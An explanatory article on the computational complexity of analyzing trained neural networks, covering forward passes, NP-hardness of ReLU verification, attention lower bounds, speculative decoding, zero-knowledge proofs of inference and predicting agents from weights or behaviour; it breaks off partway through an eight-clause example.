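# Computational complexity of analyzing trained neural networks

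## What is being asked when someone analyzes a trained network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through many small adjustments. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on an input and look at the output. They can also study the weights directly to try to learn things that a few runs would miss, for instance that the network never gives a certain answer, or that a small part of it produces a certain behaviour. Computational complexity theory studies how much computation problems require, and researchers in the field have proved many theorems about how much computation this kind of analysis requires. The amount varies enormously depending on the question being asked about the network.

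### A network is a fixed function

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers v, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b and applies a simple function f to every result, so that its output is f(Wv + b). That output is the next layer's input. After training, the tables and constants no longer change, and the whole stack amounts to one mathematical function: the same input always gives the same output. (Chatbots can answer the same question in two ways because the software around the network picks words at random, using probabilities that the network computes.)

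A layer consists of units that each produce one number. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), which replaces negative values with 0. A ReLU network consists of such units, though its last layer often outputs z directly.

Bollig gives two small ReLU networks, each with two inputs x and y, three hidden units and one output. In one, the hidden units compute max(0, x − y), max(0, y) and max(0, −y), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. Since max(0, y) − max(0, −y) is y, the output is max(0, x − y) + y, which is the larger of x and y. A few lines of algebra therefore show what this network computes for every input.

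The other network has less friendly weights. Call its middle units A, B and C:

- A = max(0, 0.33x + 0.2y)
- B = max(0, −0.1x + 1.13y)
- C = max(0, 1.03x − 1.03y)
- output = 0.24A + 0.84B + 0.97C + 0.07

In the three runs Bollig lists, this network, too, returns roughly the larger input: (3, 2) gives 3.049, (4, 9) gives 9.026 and (4, 93) gives 92.79. But on (−3, −2), all three weighted sums are negative, so A, B and C are all 0 and the network returns the leftover constant 0.07, although the larger input is −2. This failure can be found by looking at the signs of the weights, but not from the three runs.

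A forward pass is one run of a network on one input, and its arithmetic operations are easy to count. A layer of n units that each read n numbers has n² weights, and each weight is used in exactly one multiplication. A network of ten such layers, each 1,000 units wide, needs about ten million multiplications for any input, and about as many additions. Bollig's toy networks need nine multiplications. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, reuse the same weights in many places, so they need more multiplications than they have weights, but the architecture still fixes the number in advance.

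### The questions

Suppose a network chooses an agent's actions and someone wants to predict them. They can run the network, read its weights, or both. The computation required depends on which of three things they want to know.

**What will the agent do in this one situation?** If the predictor knows the situation exactly, one forward pass gives the answer. For the second toy network and the input (4, 9), the pass takes nine multiplications.

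**Will the agent ever do X, in any of a given set of situations?** For the toy network, we can ask whether the output ever differs from the larger input by more than 2 when x and y are both between −10 and 10. It does at (−3, −2), where the difference is 2.07. If it never did, running the network on individual inputs could not prove that, because the set contains infinitely many inputs. Deciding such questions is called verification. Bollig gives more practical examples. An image classifier should keep its answer when someone alters a picture slightly. A loan system should give the same verdict to two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity. A small network that replaces a large one should agree with it on every relevant input.

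**How often does the agent do X, on average?** Answering this requires a rule for drawing situations at random. For the toy network, suppose x and y are drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and the question is how often the network returns exactly 0.07. Sampling, which means running the network on 1,000 random inputs and counting, gives the share to within about one percentage point. Here the weights also give the exact share, because units A, B and C are all 0 precisely when x is negative and y lies between x and about 0.09x, a wedge that covers 11.4 percent of the square. A mechanistic estimate is one that someone deduces from the weights in this way, without sampled runs.

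An answer to one of these questions can be of little use in answering another. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random runs will almost certainly show no misbehavior. Its average rate of misbehavior is close to zero, but there are still inputs on which it misbehaves.

Asking why a network made a decision can mean asking which features of the input determined it. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a journal whose software rejects a paper. The editor could explain the rejection by giving the smallest change that would have reversed it, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor could instead give a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. For example, the software might reject any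 paper with more than ten pages and a font below 11 points. The editor could also give a rate, such as that the software accepts only one in twenty papers that fail to cite the journal. Barceló and colleagues turn each kind of explanation into a precise problem about networks with yes/no inputs. Checking a sufficient reason is a form of verification, because it requires checking a claim about all inputs that share the named features.

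Others want to know which units produce a given output. On the input (4, 9), unit B of the toy network contributes 8.21 to the output of 9.03, unit A contributes 0.75, and unit C contributes nothing. With A and C deleted, the network returns 8.28. A circuit is a subset of units that reproduces a behaviour when the rest is removed or replaced. Whether B alone counts as one depends on how close to 9.03 the output must be.

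The amount of computation needed to get these answers matters in decision theory, among other fields. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, an agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. When the agent is a program, the predictor may have studied its source code or weights. What the predictor can foresee then depends on what can be computed from them and how much computation that takes.

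### How theorists measure difficulty

Complexity theory mostly studies **decision problems**, which are yes/no questions about any input from an infinite set, such as "Is this whole number even?" Restricting the answers to yes and no loses little. To find the smallest number of features that must change to flip a network's classification, one can ask whether changing at most k features flips it, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the answer is yes.

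An algorithm runs in **polynomial time**, which this field calls "fast", if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. A forward pass runs in polynomial time, but trying every setting of n on/off switches does not, because there are 2ⁿ settings. When n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The standard example of a problem that seems to need something like the 2ⁿ search is **3-SAT**. Its input is a formula over variables that can be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true at once. Take the formula

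(p or q or not r) and (not p or q or r) and (not p or not q or not r).

Setting p false and q true satisfies the formula. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, which can be checked by hand. With 300 variables there are too many to check one by one, though well-designed programs can often avoid checking them all.

**NP** is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence. For 3-SAT, the evidence is a satisfying assignment. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full grid takes seconds. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose yes-answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still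 open at the end of November 2026, and most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

**coNP**, the counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose no-answers can be checked quickly. One example is "Is this formula false under every assignment?", because a single satisfying assignment shows that the answer is no. Another is "Does this network avoid X on every input?", at least when inputs are strings of yes/no features, because a forward pass on one input where the network does X shows that the answer is no. Nobody knows a general way to write a short, quickly checkable proof that the answer to either question is yes.

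Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using a **reduction**, a fast translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answer. Suppose a program can tell, from a table of who knows whom, whether a town contains k people who are all strangers to one another. If we flip every entry in the table, the same program detects k people who all know one another. Finding mutual strangers is therefore at least as hard as finding mutual acquaintances. Similarly, a reduction from 3-SAT to a question about networks shows that the network question is at least as hard as 3-SAT, but not the reverse. Researchers proved verification NP-hard this way.

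A problem is **NP-hard** if every problem in NP reduces to it, and **NP-complete** if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that NP-complete problems exist, and 3-SAT is the best known of them. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Likewise, a complete problem for any other class is one of the hardest problems in that class.

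Questions of the form "is there a choice that works in all cases?" make up the **second level of the polynomial hierarchy**, written Σ₂ᵖ. One example takes any true/false formula, not necessarily in 3-SAT form, splits its variables into two groups, and asks whether the first group can be set so that the formula is true whatever values the second group takes. In the sample formula, setting p false and q true works for either value of r. A proposed choice is much harder to check than in NP, because it has to be checked against every case. Most theorists believe these problems are strictly harder than those in NP. The question "Are there five features that settle this decision, whatever values the others take?" has the same form.

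**#P** (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP. For example, the NP problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment becomes the #P problem of counting how many it has. The sample formula has five, since each of its three clauses rules out a different one of the eight assignments. When the inputs are finite in number and equally likely, finding how often X happens on average is also a counting problem: count the inputs on which X happens and divide by the total number of inputs. Counting is at least as hard as anything in the polynomial hierarchy, by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda that Lance Fortnow recounts in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The post was prompted by Anthropic's proof, in November 2026, that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a #P-complete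 function of a matrix. Whether unrestricted algorithms can solve #P problems in polynomial time remains unknown.

These classes measure an input by a single size n, which can hide an easy special case. **Fixed-parameter tractability** (FPT) treats one quantity k separately. A problem has this property if some algorithm solves it in time F(k) · nᶜ, where F can grow arbitrarily fast and c does not depend on k. Suppose a building needs cameras at its junctions so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end, and the budget is k cameras. An algorithm can choose a corridor without a camera, try placing one at each end, and repeat for each choice. After k rounds there are at most 2ᵏ attempts, which is 1,024 for k = 10, however large the building. The **clique** problem, finding k people who all know one another, seems to have no such algorithm. Testing every group of ten among 1,000 people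 takes about 2.6 × 10²³ tests, and in every known algorithm the exponent of n grows with k. Clique is complete for the class **W[1]**, and researchers generally assume that FPT ≠ W[1], which would mean that no algorithm running in time F(k) · nᶜ solves it. For neural networks, a natural choice of k is the number of inputs.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, and what replaced it

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem can't be solved in polynomial time, but NP-hardness doesn't establish how much longer it takes. To get a more precise bound, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the **Exponential Time Hypothesis** (ETH) in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Under ETH, adding a fixed number of variables always doubles the work in the worst case. For 27 years researchers used ETH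 to derive precise lower bounds for hundreds of problems, including some about neural networks.

ETH is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch describe in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) and neighbouring posts. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic followed with its own algorithm. The exponent in OpenAI's bound grows almost in proportion to n but eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, which would be impossible under ETH.

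Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their proofs but may still be true, and much of what was lost can be recovered from the **Satisfiability Hypothesis** (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. SH therefore excludes an exponent such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Bounds proved from ETH become slightly weaker under SH. For example, if a reduction turns a formula of size s into a network of size about s², ETH excluded algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than the square root of the network's size, while SH excludes an exponent equal to the size to the power 0.49.

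The discount absorbs logarithmic factors, and some results about small parameters need other support. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm for clique runs in time F(k) · n^o(k), so the exponent of n must grow in proportion to k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* reports that a separate conjecture by Stefan Szeider, about finding cliques in a k-by-k grid, implies the same bound. The weaker assumption FPT ≠ W[1] also survives, and it still rules out algorithms whose exponent of n stays constant as k grows.

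None of this helps anyone who has a formula to solve. Szeider computed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Both thresholds far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2^266.

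### What a hardness theorem rules out

If a question about networks is NP-hard, then no algorithm answers it both quickly and correctly for every network, unless P = NP. This conclusion depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, and events in October 2026 showed that a widely believed assumption can fail. It concerns algorithms that must always be right, so it may not apply to a method that sometimes gives up or returns an approximate answer. It also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instance of each size.

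Hardness is therefore a property of a family of instances, never of a single one. For any one network, the question of whether its output ever exceeds 10 has a fixed answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it instantly. The difficulty is finding a single method that gives the right answer for every network. Some networks in the family are easy to analyze, such as Bollig's first toy network, which takes one line of algebra. If P ≠ NP, there are hard ones among the networks that a reduction produces, whose weights a mathematician chose to encode a 3-SAT formula.

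Experience with other NP-complete problems gives some reason for hope. Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people now solve, or approximate well, many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, and that a proof of NP-completeness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches. Whether trained networks resemble the easy instances or the hard ones is an empirical question that a reduction cannot settle.

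## Does predicting one decision from the weights cost more than running the network?

A predictor who has the weights and knows the exact input needs only one forward pass, so the question "does this network do X on this input?" is in P. The NP-hardness results for verification don't apply, because verification is hard when it has to search through many possible inputs, and here there is only one. A network that writes text produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *APEX* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, states that generating T tokens takes T runs of the model.

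Predicting one decision from the weights need not take more computation than running the network, and for some networks it can take less. With Bollig's first toy network, for example, a predictor who has done the algebra can just compare the two inputs. Finding one method that takes less computation than the forward pass on every network is much harder.

For some networks, predicting one decision from weights the predictor has not seen before takes at least about as much work as running the network. Suppose each unit reads every number in the previous layer, and every weight affects the output on a given input. A predictor that skips one weight will give the same answer for two networks that differ only in that weight but behave differently, so it will be wrong about one of them. The predictor must therefore read every weight, which takes about as much work as the forward pass, since that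 uses each weight in a single multiplication. Long study of the weights beforehand might turn up a shorter equivalent program. The argument also gives only a weak limit for transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, because they apply the same weights to every token and so do far more arithmetic than reading the weights once requires.

### Can extra processors skip the layers?

A predictor with many processors might finish sooner even if the total arithmetic stays the same. The standard test case is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a Boolean circuit for given inputs. A Boolean circuit is a set of gates, each of which computes true or false from the outputs of earlier gates. Machta, DeDeo and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Complexity of Random Boolean Circuits*, explain why this problem seems hard to speed up with parallel computing. One processor can evaluate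 N gates in roughly N steps. Many processors can evaluate a whole layer at once, so the number of steps falls to the number of layers. To go much faster, an algorithm would have to skip layers, which they compare to predicting a system's future without simulating it step by step.

Other problems can be solved much faster in parallel. Half a million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log N. The circuit value problem is P-complete, so if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NC, but nobody has proved it.

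The same difficulty applies to neural networks. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − x − y) outputs 1 when x and y are both 0, and 0 when either is 1. This makes it a NOR gate, and any Boolean circuit can be built from NOR gates. A circuit of N NOR gates can therefore be written as a ReLU network with N units and the same number of layers, so a general method for finding a deep ReLU network's output without computing each layer in turn would also work for circuits.

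This evidence is narrower than it may sound. It concerns time on a parallel machine, so it does not exclude a method that does half the arithmetic. It also needs depth that grows with the size of the problem. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC^1-Hard Problems* (2024) includes a proof that circuits of constant depth can simulate a two-layer ReLU network. A language model with 32 layers leaves little to skip in one pass. Writing 1,000 tokens, however, chains 32,000 layers together, which is closer to what the theory describes. (Agents that run for very many steps raise a further question, to which the time hierarchy theorem applies.)

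P-completeness is also a worst-case notion, and Machta and colleagues found that some random circuits are easy. They studied circuits in which each gate reads two randomly chosen gates from the layer above. If 40 percent of the gates are OR and 60 percent AND, the share of true outputs eventually shrinks by a fifth with every layer. By their formula, a circuit 1,000 gates wide becomes entirely false after about 31 layers, so there is no need to evaluate any layers after that. With three inputs per gate and an OR share between one third and two thirds, the outputs stay mixed, and the only apparent way to get the answer is to evaluate the layers one by one.

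### Attention, the expensive part of a transformer

On long texts, the step of a transformer that takes the most computation is attention, which lets each token draw on information from the others. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are lists of d numbers. For token i, the head multiplies the query with each key entry by entry, adds up the products, rescales the sum, and raises e to the result. The output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers. This takes n² comparisons per head for a text of n tokens, or ten billion for 100,000 tokens, while the input and output contain only about n · d numbers. An algorithm that avoided listing all the pairs of tokens might run in time close to n.

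Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, gave the first evidence that no such algorithm exists. They started from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, it asks whether some vector in the first list has no 1 in common with some vector in the second. They translated this into asking whether any pair has a score of at least some threshold t, and then built an attention problem that answers the question:

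- The vectors of the first list become queries. Those of the second list, multiplied by a constant C, become keys with value 1.
- In the simplest variant, which adds without averaging, the output for a query is the sum of e^(C · score) over all the keys.
- If no pair reaches t, every output is at most n · e^(C(t−1)). If some pair does, one output is at least e^(Ct).
- With C = 2 ln n, the second number is n times the first, so a look at the n outputs settles the matter.

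A fast attention algorithm would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem quickly. Duman Keles and colleagues extended the proof to ordinary attention, which uses averaging, and to approximations with bounded relative error. Their proof requires d to grow faster than log n and concerns worst-case inputs.

Until October 2026, the usual reason to believe that orthogonal vectors is hard was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT whose clauses join k variables, and states that as k grows, the best possible running time approaches the 2ⁿ steps of trying every assignment. SETH implies ETH, so the algorithms that refuted ETH also refuted SETH. The orthogonal vectors hypothesis states that no algorithm solves the problem in time n^(2−ε) for any constant ε > 0 when d is a large enough multiple of log n. SETH implies this hypothesis, but nobody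 has shown the reverse, so the hypothesis could still be true. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (November 2026) states the bound of Duman Keles and colleagues in terms of the orthogonal vectors hypothesis.

Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, showed that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the entries in the queries and keys. They took d proportional to log n. If all entries are much smaller than √(log n), their algorithm approximates attention very accurately in almost linear time, n^(1+o(1)). If entries can be as large as a certain multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can match that accuracy in time n^(2−q) for any constant q > 0, assuming SETH. Intuitively, entries of size B allow scores of about B² after rescaling. Once B² is comparable to log n, a single key can outweigh all n others together, and the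 algorithm has to find it. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, in *Support Basis*, report that the small-entry condition rarely holds in practice.

*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) rules out even crude fast methods for worst-case inputs. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½. The paper proves that at Alman and Song's threshold, no algorithm running in time n^(2−q) can guarantee a smaller error. Even after any polynomial amount of preprocessing of a text's stored keys and values, no algorithm can answer each new query in time n^(1−q) with such a guarantee. These results do not rule out methods that exploit the structure of typical texts, and many such methods work well.

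Both papers derived their bounds from SETH through the problem of finding a nearly closest pair between two lists of vectors. Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in 2019 that this problem has a truly subquadratic algorithm exactly when orthogonal vectors does, so the bounds should also hold under the weaker hypothesis that orthogonal vectors has no such algorithm.

In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved that a running time of about L · H · n² is essentially optimal for a transformer with L layers of H heads, so computing many heads together cannot save much. The proof assumes either SETH or the three-list version of the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, and the refutation of SETH does not affect the second. It encodes one list of vectors in the weights, one vector per head, so the weights are part of the hard instance. For d as large as n, they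 proved without either hypothesis that any algorithm built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms must do about as much work as L · H separate matrix multiplications, provided that the exponent of matrix multiplication is greater than 2.

### Cheap guesses

Exact prediction seems to take about as much computation as running the network once, but a good guess can take much less. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, depends on this. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes it, a small draft model proposes several tokens. The large model can write only one token at a time, but it can check in a single forward pass whether it would have written each of them. The software discards the draft from the first rejected token onward.

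*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical speed-up from speculative decoding at two to three times, with no change in the distribution of outputs. If the large model accepts each proposed token with probability α, a draft of k tokens yields on average (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α) tokens per pass of the large model. For α = 0.8 and k = 5, that is 3.7 tokens. The formula in *Strong Drafts Need Compact Memories* (2026) also includes drafting time. If the draft model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the five proposals add half a pass, and the speed-up is 3.7 / 1.5 ≈ 2.5.

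Drafters' guesses quickly get worse as they reach further ahead. In *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026), the speed-up from a drafter called Eagle-3 on a news summarization test fell from 2.24 to 1.83 when the draft grew to 16 tokens. At that length, another method's acceptance rate dropped to 6.3 percent, and generation ran at 0.36 times its speed without drafting. Published comparisons between drafters also need caution. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the gap between the fastest and slowest methods was 4.60 times the normal speed in the original reports. It shrank to 2.84 when the researchers remeasured the methods, and to 1.53 when they also retrained them under the same conditions.

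Acceptance rates can overstate how well a draft model predicts the large model's choices. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) distinguishes two cases. When the large model always picks its most likely token, the software accepts a proposal only if it matches that token, so acceptance measures correct prediction. When the large model picks at random, acceptance depends on how much the two models' probabilities overlap. For example, if both models give "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each, the software accepts every proposal, but the draft model has no better than an even chance of matching the word the large model would have picked on its own. Errors also accumulate, so a draft model that predicts each token correctly 80 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of predicting 20 tokens in a row. Speculative decoding reduces waiting time but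 not arithmetic, since the large model still processes every token in the final text, plus the rejected ones.

### Letting someone else run the network

A predictor who can't or won't run the network might ask someone else to run it and report the output, but the other party could use a model that needs less computation or invent the answer. A zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, addresses this problem. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies zk-SNARKs to training, describes their properties. Someone who ran the computation honestly can always produce a proof that the checker accepts. The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so the weights can stay secret. Its size and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

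Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, however. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to create a 183-kilobyte proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. A modern graphics processor can run that model on a page of text in less time than the check takes, so the proof mainly helps someone who has no such processor or no access to the weights. In the paper's own protocol, the operator commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes and gives weaker assurance, since the checker sees only a sample of the run. *NanoZK* (2026) instead produces a separate proof for each layer, so many machines can work on them at once.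 Checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.

Proving a network's decision to others doesn't reduce the computation needed to find it. Someone still has to run the network, and producing the proof takes much more computation than the run itself. Others can then verify the result with little computation.

### What a real predictor doesn't know

So far the predictor has known everything that goes into the run. In practice some of this information is usually missing, so the prediction has to cover a set of possible inputs instead of one.

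The most obvious thing a predictor may not know is the full context. If it knows all of an agent's instructions except today's date, it can cover every date in a year with 365 runs. If it doesn't know ten tokens of a message the agent will receive, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs.

The predictor may also lack the random seed, the number from which the software generates its "random" choices. Knowing the seed would let it reproduce every choice. One forward pass gives the exact probabilities of the next token even without the seed, but the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. If each of 100 tokens could plausibly go two ways, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, replies. The predictor can count the seed as part of the input and ask whether any seed leads to X, which is a verification question, or how many do, which is a question about averages.

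The least obvious obstacle to predicting a decision from the weights is rounding, which depends on the order of the operations. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the added 1 is lost in rounding, whereas (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get results that differ in the last digits. This normally doesn't affect the decision, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is selected and so affect everything the network writes afterwards. To be certain of the decision, the predictor has to show that it is the same for every rounding that could occur.

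Suppose the second toy network controls an agent that acts whenever the output exceeds 9. On the input (4, 9) the output is 9.026, so the agent acts. If the predictor knows y only to one decimal place, y could be anything from 8.95 to 9.05, and the output ranges from about 8.98 to 9.08. The predictor then can't tell whether the agent will act, even if it knows every weight. A little algebra is enough to find the output range here, but for larger input sets and larger networks the predictor faces the problem that theorists proved NP-hard.

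### Watching the agent instead

Some predictors can't see the weights and have only a record of past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what can be inferred from such a record about new situations. They generously assumed that the agent chooses as if it maximized expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, that this model is right about what each decision leads to in the observed environment, and that the observer sees all the outcomes. The limits they found come from missing information, so more computing power doesn't remove them.

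Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the record, treatment 0 works for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 percent. The AI then has to treat new patients who take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. They constructed two internal models that fit the record equally well. Under one, treatment 0 would help 20 percent of the new patients and treatment 1 would help 80 percent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. An agent with the first model chooses treatment 1 and an agent with the second chooses treatment 0, but no amount of observation in the old environment can tell the two agents apart.

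The data narrow the possible advantage of treatment 1 in the agent's model from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if the share of patients who have the new blood pressure level and recover under treatment 1, plus the share who have that level and fail to recover under treatment 0, exceeds 100 percent. With shares of 75 and 45 percent, the condition holds. It can only hold if the new level was already common in the old environment, so behaviour predicts decisions better in new situations that resemble familiar ones. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds further.

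Other questions remain open regardless of the data. Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer cannot rule out any decision if they know that something about the environment will change but not how. The same holds if the agent pursues some internal goal whose relation to the observed outcomes is unknown. Behaviour also cannot show whether a decision is fair according to the agent's own model, meaning that the model would predict the same result if the person belonged to a different group.

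Someone who has the weights can avoid some of these limits by describing the new patients to the medical AI, running it, and seeing which treatment it chooses, without working out its internal model first. But this requires a description of the new situation. Someone who knows only that something will change has to consider every situation that might arise.

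## Why is it hard to decide whether a network can ever do something?

A forward pass shows what a network does on one input. Verification must cover every input in a set, and the set is usually infinite. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can do this correctly in polynomial time for every network.

### The verification problem

An instance of the problem consists of:

- a ReLU network whose weights and constants are fractions, so that a computer can store them exactly
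- an input set, described by linear inequalities on the inputs, such as −10 ≤ x ≤ 10 or x + 2y ≤ 3
- an output set, described by linear inequalities on the outputs, such as output ≥ 9

The question is whether any input in the input set produces an output in the output set. If the output set describes some behaviour X, "yes" means that the network can do X. Many papers call this question "reachability" and use "verification" for the opposite question of whether every input avoids the output set. An algorithm that answers one also answers the other, but a "yes" to reachability is much easier to prove than a "yes" to verification.

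*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied verification to 45 prototype networks for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder nearby, and either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a turn. Katz and colleagues proved that a network could never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder was close and on a collision course. Here the input set contains all such encounters, and the output set contains the outputs that amount to "clear of conflict".

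### Turning a formula into a network

To show that verification is NP-hard, we need a fast translation from 3-SAT formulas to verification instances that preserves the answer. Soltanalian (2026) gives a particularly clean one in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* and uses it to prove that adding random noise to the weights does not make verification easy for every network.

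Each true/false variable of the formula becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal is a variable or its negation. The literal p has the value p, and the literal "not p" has the value 1 − p. The network has one hidden layer, with four units for each clause:

- Three literal units, one per literal, each compute max(0, ℓ − ½), where ℓ is the value of the literal. The output adds ⅔ of each result.
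- One overflow unit computes max(0, L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three literal values. The output subtracts the result.

The clause (p or q or not r), for example, contributes this amount to the output:

⅔ · [max(0, p − ½) + max(0, q − ½) + max(0, ½ − r)] − max(0, (p + q − r)/3)

If all inputs are 0 or 1, a true literal adds ⅔ · ½ = ⅓ and a false literal adds nothing. The overflow unit then removes the surplus when more than one literal is true:

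| True literals in the clause | Added by literal units | Subtracted by overflow unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

A satisfied clause therefore adds ⅓ to the output, and an unsatisfied one adds 0. For a formula with m clauses, the output is m/3 exactly when the inputs encode an assignment that satisfies every clause. The verification question is whether the output can reach m/3 when every input lies between 0 and 1.

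### Why inputs between 0 and 1 never help

The network also accepts inputs such as 0.4, which stand for neither true nor false. The input set can't exclude them, because any set described by linear inequalities that contains 0 and 1 also contains every number between them. If such an input gave an output of m/3 for a formula that no assignment satisfies, the translation would give the wrong answer.

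Let d be the distance from an input to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. Since |ℓ − ½| = ½ − d, a literal unit's contribution ⅔ · max(0, ℓ − ½) simplifies to (ℓ − d)/3. Adding up the three literal units gives L − D/3, where D is the sum of the three distances. After the overflow unit subtracts max(0, L − ⅓), the clause contributes

min(L, ⅓) − D/3.

Now round every input to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, with ½ going to 1. There are two cases for each clause.

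- If the clause is true after rounding, it now contributes ⅓. Before rounding it contributed at most ⅓, because min(L, ⅓) is at most ⅓ and D is never negative.
- If the clause is false after rounding, it now contributes 0. Each of its literals had a value of at most ½, so the value equalled the distance d, and L equalled D/3. The clause contributed min(L, ⅓) − L, which is at most 0.

Rounding therefore never lowers any clause's contribution. For example, at p = 0.2, q = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the clause (p or q or not r) contributes 0.1. After rounding to p = 0, q = 1 and r = 1, the clause is true and contributes ⅓.

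The network's highest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Soltanalian also checked this on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, using software that finds a network's exact maximum. The results matched the predicted values to within 10⁻¹⁴.

Building the network from a 3-SAT formula takes only a few steps per clause. A fast algorithm for verification would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so verification is NP-hard.

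### An example with eight clauses

Three variables p, q and r allow eight different clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Let F be the formula that contains all eight. Every assignment makes exactly one of the clauses false, so no assignment satisfies F. For example, if p, q and r are all false, the clause (p or q or r) is false.

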